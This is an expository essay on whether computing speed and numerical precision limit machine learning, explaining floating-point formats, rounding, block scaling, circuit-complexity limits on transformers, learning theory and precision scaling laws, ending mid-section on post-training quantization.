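# Whether computing speed and numerical precision limit what learning algorithms can do

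## What speed, precision and a bottleneck are

A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program's outputs fit a body of data. The machine that runs it has a limited speed, the number of arithmetic operations it does per second, and a limited precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. People who forecast artificial intelligence want to know whether either limit holds back general capability. If so, capability depends on hardware, and chip production, electricity and budgets set the pace. If not, new ideas set the pace, and one good algorithm could bring a large jump in capability on existing machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats capability as the result of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation an algorithm needs to reach a fixed level of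 performance. It also lists the shortages that could stall progress: human researchers, data, and computation for training, for experiments or for running the AI systems that help with research.

Nearly all current systems learn by gradient descent. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that depend on adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate,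 sets the size of the step. The program then repeats the process with the next batch. Precision matters because each update is usually tiny compared with the weight it changes. Each update also starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so delay matters too.

### Total compute, speed and delay

"Computing power" can mean several things, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another. One meaning is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is used to produce a model, and inference compute is used to run it. NVIDIA (2025), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, puts the training compute of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of yottaflops, or roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

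Speed is the number of operations per second, and lowering precision by using fewer bits for each number increases it. Carson (2026) reports in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* that El Capitan, the world's fastest computer at the time of writing, solves a large system of equations at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second with 64-bit numbers throughout. When the benchmark's rules let it do much of the work in fewer bits and correct the answer afterwards, the effective rate is 16.7 × 10¹⁸. At those two rates, 10²⁶ operations would take about 21 months or about ten weeks. Among AI chips, NVIDIA's H100 has twice the peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and on the company's newer Blackwell chips 4-bit arithmetic is two to three times faster than 8-bit.

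The delay of a single step matters separately from the total amount of computation and the rate, because the updates of gradient descent come one after another. A slow machine can reach the same total by running longer, and buying more machines can raise the rate, but neither shortens a chain of steps that have to happen in order. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of 736 sequences of 8,192 tokens each, which takes about 1.7 million successive updates. At one second per update, they would take 19 days. More chips can share the work inside one update, until communication between them cancels the gain, but they can't compute update 1,000 before update 999.

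### How a machine stores a number

Computers hold fractional numbers in floating point, which is scientific notation in base two. A number has a sign, an exponent and a significand (also called the mantissa), and its value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand

where the offset is a constant of the format. The exponent bits set the dynamic range, the span between the largest and the smallest size of number that the format can hold. The significand bits set the fineness. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, stores seven significand bits and therefore divides the interval from 1 to 2 into 128 equal steps of about 0.0078. The interval from 64 to 128 also has 128 steps, but there each step is 0.5. The absolute spacing grows with the number, while the relative error stays about the same: with rounding to the nearest value it is never more than half the spacing near 1, provided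 that the result is within range.

The table lists the formats that matter for AI. The limits for FP32 and FP16 come from *Half precision wave simulation* (Gao and Harms, 2023), and those for the two kinds of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2, come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022). The digits in the FP8 names are the numbers of exponent (E) and mantissa (M) bits.

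| Format | Bits (sign + exponent + significand) | Largest value | Smallest value at full fineness | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 (1 + 8 + 23) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 16 (1 + 5 + 10) | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 (1 + 8 + 7) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 8 (1 + 4 + 3) | 448 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 8 (1 + 5 + 2) | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 0.25 |
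| NVFP4, before scaling | 4 (1 + 2 + 1) | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

FP16 and BF16 both use sixteen bits but divide them differently between range and precision. BF16 has the same range as FP32 but an eighth of FP16's precision. Small gradients can fall below FP16's range and become zero, so engineers usually multiply the loss by a large factor before they compute gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor. FP8 has two formats with the same trade-off. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights and for the signals that pass through the network, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients.

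Exceeding a number format's range is a different failure from losing precision. In *DeepStability*, Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le (2022) examined 252 code changes that dealt with numerical instability in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two main deep-learning libraries of the time. Overflow, a result too large for the format, accounted for 47% of the errors, underflow (too small) for 16% and loss of precision for 34%. One of their cases is the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each. In FP32, the exponential of a score of 100 exceeds the largest number in the format, so the program divides infinity by infinity, and the invalid result spreads through the weights until learning stops. Subtracting the largest score from all of them first prevents the overflow without extra bits and leaves the probabilities mathematically unchanged.

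A label such as "trained in FP8" usually refers only to the inputs of the large matrix multiplications, where most of the operations are. The chip adds up the products in a wider format, and the optimizer, which updates the weights, keeps its own copy of them in FP32. In NVIDIA's 4-bit run, the engineers also left 16% of the linear layers, which do those multiplications, in BF16. Quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers in fewer bits, is nearly always partial during training.

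### Rounding

Most results fall between two values that the format can hold, so the machine must round to one of them. Rounding to nearest takes the closer value, and the usual rule for a tie takes the one whose last bit is zero. Stochastic rounding selects one at random, with the closer value more likely. If w lies between neighbours w⁻ and w⁺, the machine rounds up with probability (w − w⁻)/(w⁺ − w⁻) and down otherwise, so the expected value of the result is exactly w.

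If a weight is 1 and an update is 0.001, the exact sum is 1.001. The nearest BF16 values are 1 and 1.0078, so rounding to nearest returns 1 and the update is lost. FP16 can represent 1.00098, so it keeps nearly all of the update. If the update is added a thousand times and the result is stored in the same format after every step, BF16 with rounding to nearest still gives 1 and FP16 gives about 1.98, while the true answer is 2. BF16 with stochastic rounding moves up by a full step of 0.0078 about one time in eight, so it gives 2 on average, give or take 0.08.

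In real training, updates are even smaller relative to the weights. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that rounding to nearest in BF16 drops any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) measured weights and updates in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The median weight was about 0.025 and a typical update about 0.000001. A change must exceed 0.000061, about sixty times the typical update, to move a weight of that size to the next BF16 value. The threshold in FP16 is eight times lower, but a single update is still too small to reach it.

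The FP32 copy exists for this reason. Near 0.025, adjacent FP32 values are less than two billionths apart, so the copy records every one of these updates. The BF16 weights, which the model runs on, change once enough updates have accumulated in the same direction, so rounding delays the updates to those weights without erasing them.

Stochastic rounding adds noise. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) describes a toy problem that takes 4,600 steps in FP32 but an average of 7,700 in BF16 with stochastic rounding, because very small updates turn into rare random jumps. It proposes larger steps as a remedy. The rounding rule can matter apart from the number of bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't fully describe a precision limit. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) studies models that carry a running memory of the text, called the recurrent state, from token to token. Holding that memory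 in BF16 with rounding to nearest made the affected models write longer answers. Stochastic rounding, also at sixteen bits, brought length and accuracy back to FP32 levels in four of the five.

### One scale factor for a block of numbers

At eight bits and below, the range of a format is too narrow for the numbers in a network, so engineers let many numbers share one scale factor. Each value is the stored number times the scale. *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (Islam and Mikaitis, 2026) describes the MX formats, an industry standard in which 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in FP8, with one further FP32 scale for the whole array. The FP8 scale adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per number.

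Before scaling, a 4-bit element can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, a scale of 0.005 maps it to 6, and the block can hold magnitudes of 0, 0.0025, 0.005 and so on up to 0.03. If the same block also contains an outlier of 0.3, the scale rises tenfold. The smallest non-zero magnitude is then 0.025, and every weight with a magnitude below 0.0125 rounds to zero. Smaller blocks help because an outlier reduces the resolution of 15 neighbours instead of 31. The finer scale also helps, because a power-of-two scale can be nearly twice the ideal, which leaves the top values of the 4-bit grid unused.

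### Bottlenecks, limits and costs

Whether speed or precision limits a learning algorithm depends on how inputs combine, which economists measure with elasticity. The elasticity of a result with respect to an input is the percentage change in the result caused by a one percent change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. For a result Y and an input X, it is ∂log Y/∂log X. If Y = X^0.3, the elasticity is 0.3 at every value of X, and doubling X raises Y by 23%.

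A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result however much one adds of the other inputs. The elasticities for those other inputs have fallen close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a case that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a training run needs two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and researchers cut the compute used by one of them to a tenth. The total drops from 100 to 55. Another tenfold improvement brings it to 50.5, and no further improvement to that process can bring it below 50. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improved process has gone from 0.5 to 0.09 to 0.01, and the other process has become the bottleneck. An elasticity measured today therefore applies to improvements of a few percent and may be a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold improvement. How fast it falls depends on how well the inputs can replace one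 another. A high elasticity for compute also doesn't make compute a bottleneck, since better algorithms may still raise capability on the same machines.

A limit in principle is stricter, because nothing else can make up for it. A program that already uses half of a chip's peak rate can gain at most a factor of two from better use of that chip. Many apparent limits on precision are not limits in this sense, because more parameters, time or money can overcome them. No 4-bit element can equal 2.5, but two weights of 2 and 0.5 that act on the same input add up to it. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, the 4-bit format of the MX family, its loss was worse than with NVFP4, but training on 36% more tokens closed the gap.

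The vanishing update of 0.001 is a limit only for a learner that must store its weights in BF16 and round to nearest. For that learner, repeating the update a million times still leaves the weight unchanged. Keeping an FP32 copy of the weights removes the limit but takes more memory, and stochastic rounding removes it but adds noise. Whether precision or speed limits learning therefore depends on which parts of the setup are assumed to be fixed.

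### Measuring capability

Testing for a bottleneck also requires a measure of the result, and the three common measures have different faults. Loss is the easiest to obtain and the smoothest, since researchers can read it at every step of training, but it may not track what a model can do. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model finished its 4-bit training with a loss slightly more than 1.5% worse than that of an otherwise identical model trained in 8-bit precision. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was a little better on average in mathematics and almost three points worse in coding, though the engineers suspect the coding gap is noise. A slightly worse loss therefore does not reliably predict which abilities will suffer, or whether any will.

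The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) into one figure per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Their fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and because benchmarks overlap, it can compare models that never sat the same test. The main weakness is the assumption that one number can stand for all abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one that mixes text and images, so a specialised model gets a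 misleading score. The scale is also arbitrary: the researchers had to pin it to one benchmark, and a model with twice the score is not twice as capable in any useful sense.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. Hours of work are easier to picture than index points, but the figure depends on which tasks are in the set, and the set can't measure the horizon of a model that completes nearly all of them. Work that succeeds only half the time also still needs checking. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is some evidence that the two measures track the same thing, though any two quantities that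 rise with each generation of models would correlate to some degree.

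## How many bits a learner needs in theory

Precision raises two separate questions. The first is which functions a network can compute with a given number of bits per number, assuming it has the right weights. The second is which functions it can learn by gradient descent when the machine rounds every gradient. A network can't learn a function it can't compute, but it may be able to compute many functions that training never finds.

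### Unlimited and finite precision

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a fixed set of numbers, its state, between steps. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1995), Siegelmann and Sontag proved that such a network can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can, if the network's numbers can have unlimited length. Their construction stores the whole memory in the digits of a single number. In base four, this number has the digit 1 for each stored 0 and the digit 3 for each stored 1, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313, or 55/64. The network adds a bit at the front by dividing the number by four and adding 1/4 or 3/4. It removes the front bit by multiplying by four and subtracting the digit.

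Each stored bit takes up two binary digits. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits, counting the implied leading 1, so it can hold twelve stored bits. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that researchers widely regard arbitrary real precision as unrealistic.

With finite precision, a state of h numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(hb) values. That is an enormous number for any real network, but whether the network can use those values to count depends on its design. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) compares several designs of recurrent network at finite precision. An LSTM can add 1 to a memory cell at every step and so keep a count, up to the limit of the number format. A GRU forms each new state as a weighted average of the old state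 and a value between −1 and 1, so it has no cell that can keep growing. Trained LSTMs learned to recognise a run of a's followed by equally many b's, even in strings longer than those in training. GRUs with the same number of bits did much worse.

### Counting with a constant number of bits

Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, a network that processes all positions of a text in parallel. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text, so theorists compare transformers with circuits of fixed depth.

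A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which determines how long it takes to run if all gates work in parallel. Theorists study how size and depth must grow with the input length n. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates bounded by some fixed power of n. These circuits use NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

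No AC⁰ circuit can take a majority vote of n bits or decide whether the number of ones is odd. With that gate, TC⁰ circuits can do both, and they can also add n numbers, multiply and divide. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time, but nobody has proved it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a constant number of bits per number can solve only problems in AC⁰ when it answers without writing out intermediate steps. Their analysis rounds after every addition, which can stop a running sum from growing. For example, a total that starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step stops at 256 in BF16, because the next number BF16 can hold is 258, and 257 rounds back down to 256. In FP32, the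 total stops at 16,777,216.

The proof uses a property of rounded addition. If one running total is at least as large as another, it remains so after the same number is added to both and the results are rounded. Such a total can rise, fall or get stuck, but repeating the same additions can't make it cycle, and telling odd from even requires a cycle of length two. Li and colleagues show that AC⁰ circuits can reproduce any sum of this kind, and therefore the whole transformer. With a constant number of bits, the transformer must fail to count, even to the extent of telling odd from even, once the input is long enough.

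If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length n, the limit on what transformers can solve rises from AC⁰ to TC⁰. Both limits are essentially tight, because constant-bit transformers can solve everything in AC⁰, and logarithmic-bit transformers everything in TC⁰, if the vectors inside them may also grow as a power of n.

Theorists disagree about how to model rounding in the logarithmic case. Li and colleagues, who round after each addition, could prove the TC⁰ limit only for numbers without an exponent. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, assumes that the machine computes each sum exactly and rounds once at the end. Under that assumption the limit also holds for floating-point numbers, even when their length grows as any fixed power of n. Raising precision from constant to logarithmic therefore adds a great deal of power, but a transformer with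 far more precision than that is still in TC⁰. A recurrent network with unlimited precision can use the extra digits because it also has unlimited steps. A transformer that answers directly has a fixed number of layers, and once it has enough bits to count, its depth limits it. Generating intermediate text adds sequential steps, and Li and colleagues prove that with enough of them even a constant-bit transformer can solve any problem that polynomial-size circuits can.

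### Averaging over a million positions

Suppose each of a million positions holds a 0 or a 1, and attention gives every position the same weight, one millionth. The result is the share of ones. To take a majority vote, the network must distinguish 500,000 ones from 500,001, or 0.5 from 0.500001. A format with b bits after the binary point and no exponent has steps of 2⁻ᵇ. Steps of one millionth therefore require about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Doubling the number of positions adds one bit, and a billion positions need 30.

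Storing numbers with an exponent changes part of this calculation. Attention spread equally over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, and if that weight rounds to zero, the attention covers none of the text. Because the exponent stores the power of two, its length only has to grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of n to prevent this. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) estimate that equal attention can span about 2,000 tokens in an 8-bit format, 2²⁶ (67 million) in FP16 and 2¹³⁴ in BF16, which is far longer than any text will ever be.

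A machine can store each vote's weight exactly and still add up the votes incorrectly. For example, if 2²⁰ positions all hold a 1, each with weight 2⁻²⁰, BF16 stores the weights exactly and the correct average is 1. But if the machine adds the terms one after another and stores the running total in BF16, the total stops growing after 256 additions, at 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024. Adding in pairs, then pairs of pairs, gives exactly 1 because every partial sum is a power of two. Li and colleagues analyse the one-after-another order and leave pairwise addition to future work. Even pairwise addition can't resolve a close vote, because neighbouring BF16 values just above one half are 0.0039 apart, which corresponds to 4,096 votes.

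The vote needs about 20 significant bits in the accumulator, where the machine keeps the running sum. Chips usually keep that sum in a wider format than the inputs, and an FP32 total can count exactly to about 16 million. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real limit on text length, and counting that many takes 18 bits. The theoretical requirement is modest and grows very slowly, and standard accumulators already meet it, provided that engineers don't narrow them along with the inputs.

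### Arithmetic in few bits

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, applied the circuit results to adding two numbers, adding many numbers, and multiplying two numbers. The transformer has a fixed number of layers. It reads the digits a few at a time, as current language models do, and has to produce the answer without intermediate steps. The table gives the width (the number of values the network holds at each position) that the proofs require for n-digit numbers.

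| Task | Constant number of bits | Bits growing with the logarithm of input length |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | grows as n² at most | constant |
| Adding many numbers | grows faster than any power of the input size | constant |
| Multiplying two numbers | grows faster than any power of the input size | grows as n² at most |

The two impossibility results follow from the fact that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority, which means determining which of two sides has more votes. A network that can add many numbers can also count votes, so if it were in AC⁰, majority would be too. Multiplication is hard for the same reason, since long multiplication ends with adding many partial products. In a constant-bit network, no single number can hold the intermediate total, so the network must spread it over more numbers as the total grows.

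The researchers then trained small transformers with three or five layers from scratch, in either FP32 or BF16, on 51.2 million generated examples for each task. Networks in both formats did well at adding two numbers. At 32 decimal digits, the FP32 networks got 99.2% of answers exactly right and the BF16 networks 94.1%. When adding three binary numbers, the BF16 networks' accuracy dropped markedly between seven and ten digits, while the FP32 networks stayed close to perfect. In binary multiplication, the BF16 networks' accuracy collapsed at around 13 digits.

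The result agrees in direction with the theorems, but the experiment can't confirm them. FP32 and BF16 both have constant precision as the proofs define it. Feng and colleagues justify calling 32 bits "logarithmic" by pointing to texts of around 100,000 tokens, but the base-two logarithm of 100,000 is about 17, barely more than BF16's 16 bits. The numbers in the test are also small. Three ten-digit binary numbers add up to at most 3,069, and theorems about inputs that grow without limit don't rule out anything at that size. A simpler explanation may be that BF16 can't represent every whole number above 256, which is where binary numbers go from eight digits to nine. Each network also trained in its own format, so rounding may have kept some BF16 networks from finding weights that would have worked, and the experiment can't distinguish this from an inability to do the computation in BF16.

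A further experiment compared the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, with a version quantized to 4-bit integers. The prompt told the model to give the result immediately, without showing intermediate steps. Quantization lowered accuracy on every task, by nearly 20% for sums of three longer numbers. In some cases, a 4-bit model with extra training on the task did no better than the original BF16 model without it.

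This is useful evidence that quantization damages mental arithmetic, but it doesn't test the theorem. The theorem restricts the values that pass through the network, including the intermediate totals. Feng and colleagues stored the weights in 4 bits but kept those values in a wider format. The errors more likely come from the small changes that quantization made to the trained weights. Precision also wasn't the main obstacle on the hardest problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from the same year, which the researchers ran for reference, multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 4.1% of the time.

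### What a learner can extract from examples

Learning theory compares two kinds of learner with different access to data. A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner receives a set of random labeled examples, which it may process in any way, and returns a predictor with a small expected error. A statistical-query learner has no access to individual examples. Instead, it submits a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the population, correct only to within a tolerance τ. For instance, it can use a query to estimate how often bit 7 is on and the label is 1.

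Parity shows how far apart the two are. Let every input consist of 50 random bits, and fix a hidden subset of the 50 positions. The label is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in the hidden subset and 0 if the number is even. Write sᵢ = 1 if position i belongs to the subset and sᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. Every example then gives one equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₅₀x₅₀ = y (mod 2)

in which the learner knows the bits x and the label y. About 52 random examples are enough on average to determine all 50 unknowns, and 60 fail less than one time in a thousand. Solving the equations by elimination takes roughly 50³, or 125,000, operations on single bits.

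A statistical-query learner must choose among 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, about 10¹⁵, and averages give it almost no information about which is right. Bit 7, for example, is on in half of the examples labelled 1 unless the hidden subset is position 7 alone. Other queries do no better, because any two different parity functions are uncorrelated over random inputs. The squares of one query's correlations with all the parity functions can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1/τ² subsets can shift the answer by more than the tolerance τ. If τ is 0.001, each query rules out at most a million candidates, and the learner needs on the order of a billion queries. For 100 bits it needs around 10²⁴ queries, while the learner that solves equations needs only about 50 more examples than it did for 50 bits.

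Gradient descent resembles a statistical-query learner in that it uses averages over examples, but each average covers a finite batch, so a sufficiently precise gradient retains traces of the individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) works out how precise it has to be. The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a fresh random batch of b examples. The machine limits every entry of the gradient to the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ, the gradient precision, so ρ = 2⁻ᵈ corresponds to d bits.

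If the batch size b and the numerical precision ρ satisfy bρ < 1/8, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any learner that works from examples, including the one that solves equations. The number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the batch size, so 4 bits are enough for one example per batch and 14 for 1,024. A similar result holds for gradient descent that uses the entire training set at every step. For a trillion examples in one batch, 43 bits are enough.

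The simulation works in two stages. The first uses gradients to answer queries. It starts with a model that outputs 1 − wΦ(x), where Φ is the query and the weight w starts at 0. The model therefore predicts 1 for every input, so only the examples labelled 0 produce an error. The gradient with respect to w is minus the batch average of Φ, with Φ counted as zero for examples labelled 1. One update with a step size of 1 writes the average into w. A mirror-image model does the same for the examples labelled 1.

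The learner then uses such answers to recover a complete example. In a batch of four, the share of examples whose first bit is 1 must be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so the learner can round a reported value of 0.71 to 3/4. It then picks 1 as the first bit with probability 3/4, draws a new batch and asks about the next bit among the examples that begin with 1. It repeats this, lengthening the prefix, until exactly one example in a batch matches. From then on every share is either 0 or 1/4, which gives the remaining bits of that example. Rounding correctly requires errors below 1/(2b), half the distance between possible shares. Encoding the queries in gradients requires errors four times smaller still, hence the 8 in the condition.

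At the other extreme, stochastic gradient descent is no stronger than statistical queries if bρ² exceeds a constant times a logarithm of the number of updates and parameters. By chance, a batch average differs from the population average by about 1/√b. When ρ is much coarser than that, the population average is an equally valid answer, so the rounded gradient carries no information about the specific examples in the batch. The problem is worse with larger batches because each example contributes less to the average. At a gradient precision of 1/128, the learner can provably simulate anything with batches of up to 15, while the proof that it can't go beyond statistical queries applies only from some multiple of 16,384. Abbe and colleagues leave open what happens in between.

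### From the theorems to a training run

Large training runs make so many queries that being confined to statistical queries may limit their learning less than the second condition might suggest. That condition seems relevant to them because they use big batches and low-precision numbers. When statistical queries simulate gradient descent, every parameter at every update counts as one query. With ρ = 1/128, the tolerance of these queries is 1/1,024, and learning a 50-bit parity takes about a billion of them. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, with its 1.7 million updates, made about 2 × 10¹⁶. The bound therefore doesn't exclude 50-bit parity for a network of that size, though it would exclude 100-bit parity. This kind of theorem describes how the number of queries needed grows with the size of the problem, and the size at which that number becomes impractical depends on the problem. Parity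 is also close to a worst case because every average hides the answer, whereas averages reveal many partial regularities in language and images.

The positive result also has weaknesses. Abbe and colleagues build the simulating network by hand. Its starting weights encode the learning algorithm to be simulated, and its activation function (the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input) has a flat middle section that keeps rounding errors from shifting weights that should stay put. They write that such a network "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". It is also slow. For 60 examples of 50 bits and a 1% chance of failure, their bound comes to about six million updates, on a task that elimination finishes in a fraction of a second. The result shows only that for each learning algorithm there is some network on which gradient descent imitates it. Under standard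 assumptions in cryptography, no single network can learn everything, and a standard network with random starting weights may fail on parity at any precision.

An engineer also can't read the two thresholds off a chip's data sheet. The precision ρ is the spacing of an even grid from −1 to 1, and no single ρ describes a floating-point format such as BF16, whose spacing is finer for numbers closer to zero. It is also unclear what to count as the batch size. NVIDIA's run used 736 sequences per update, for which the first condition would require 13 bits. If every predicted token counts as an example, the batch has six million examples and the condition requires 26 bits, but the theorem assumes independent examples, and tokens from the same text aren't independent. When a value lies well between two grid points, the theory also allows rounding in whichever direction hurts the learner most, which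 real machines don't do.

A larger gap is that the theory rounds gradients but keeps the weights exact. It therefore doesn't cover a machine that computes an update of 0.001 correctly but loses it to rounding when adding it to a BF16 weight of 1.

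## Measuring what fewer bits cost

Researchers use a precision sweep to measure how much worse a language model becomes when it is trained in 8 bits instead of 16. They train many copies of a model on the same data, vary only the number of bits, and compare the final losses. They then fit a formula to the results to estimate the loss for bit widths and model sizes that nobody has trained. The theorems about precision don't provide these estimates because they concern what becomes impossible as inputs grow without limit.

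### A scaling law with bits in it

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) fitted such a formula to 465 training runs. Their transformers had 30, 60, 110 or 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. For each combination of size and data, they trained more than 20 models, separately varying the precision, from 3 to 12 bits, of the weights, the activations (the signals that pass from layer to layer) and the key-value cache (what attention stores about earlier tokens). They used BF16 models as the reference and checked the formula's predictions in further runs with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They simulated the narrow formats by rounding numbers to a coarse grid of integers before each multiplication, so the runs measure the damage from low precision but not the gain in speed.

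The usual scaling law for language models has one term that shrinks as the model grows, one that shrinks as the data grows, and a floor:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kumar and colleagues kept this form but replaced N with an effective number of parameters, which falls with the number of bits P:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(n_w − P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(n_a − P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(n_c − P_c/γ_c))

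The subscripts stand for weights, activations and cache. Each γ is the number of extra bits needed to reduce the damage by a factor of e (about 2.7), and each n shifts the curve sideways. The table gives the fitted constants and the factors calculated from them.

| Part of the model | γ | n | Factor at 4 bits | Factor at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.67 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Activations | 2.21 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
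| Key-value cache | 0.96 | 2.42 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | | 0.19 | 0.83 |

The remaining constants are A = 4,299, B = 18,060, E = 2.765 and α = β = 0.4965. For a model with 220 million parameters and 13 billion training tokens at full precision, the parameter term is 0.310 and the data term is 0.172, which together with E give a loss of 3.247. In 8 bits the model counts as 182 million parameters and its loss is 3.277. In 4 bits it counts as only 42 million and its loss is 3.642, which is 0.395 higher than at full precision. More data can't close that gap, because even unlimited data would lower the loss by only 0.172. Closing it would take about 5.2 times as many parameters.

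Most of the damage at 4 bits comes from the activations. Runs with 3-bit activations or a 3-bit cache often diverged (the loss rose instead of falling), while runs with 3-bit weights trained normally. Part of this difference arose because the activations shared one scale factor across a whole array, while the weights had one per channel. But activations were still more sensitive when Kumar and colleagues scaled both the same way.

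To find the best precision, they assumed that the compute an operation takes is proportional to its number of bits, so that a compute budget C allows N × D × P = 16C/6. For a given budget, N_eff × D is then proportional to (N_eff/N)/P, the effective share of the parameters divided by the number of bits. The best precision is therefore the one with the highest ratio, whatever the budget. With the constants above, the ratio is 0.048 at 4 bits, 0.106 at 7, 0.103 at 8 and 0.062 at 16, which agrees with their estimate of 7 to 8 bits. If the model size is fixed in advance, the best precision instead rises with the logarithm of the compute. This applies when companies train a small model for far longer than the budget alone would justify, as they often do because a small model is cheap to run.

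There are several reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, in which the network computes its output, and kept the gradient computation in higher precision. Their formula for compute nevertheless treats every operation as low-precision, even though two of the three matrix multiplications each layer needs per update are for gradients. The formula therefore includes the savings from low-precision gradients but not the harm. The evidence for modeling lower precision as a reduction in N alone is also modest. On held-out data, their form explained 82% of the variation (R²), while one that shrinks both the parameters and the data explained 84% with one more constant. They warn that the constants depend on the architecture and the data, and they measured only loss.

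The number format may change the form of the scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression, which is simple enough for proofs, trained by gradient descent with unbiased random rounding. Integer formats have equal steps, so the rounding error is as large for small numbers as for big ones, and this shrinks the effective model size, as in the formula of Kumar and colleagues. In floating point the error is proportional to the number, and the effective model size does not shrink. Both kinds of rounding still reduce the effective amount of data and add a separate error. A law fitted to integers may therefore be a poor guide to NVFP4, whose elements are very short floating-point numbers.

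### Longer training makes later quantization worse

Engineers often train a model in 16 bits and round the weights afterwards, which is cheap and needs little or no further training. Kumar and colleagues rounded each of their finished models to several bit widths and fitted the increase in loss as

increase = 0.0598 × (D^0.507/N^0.344) × e^(1.13 − P/0.591)

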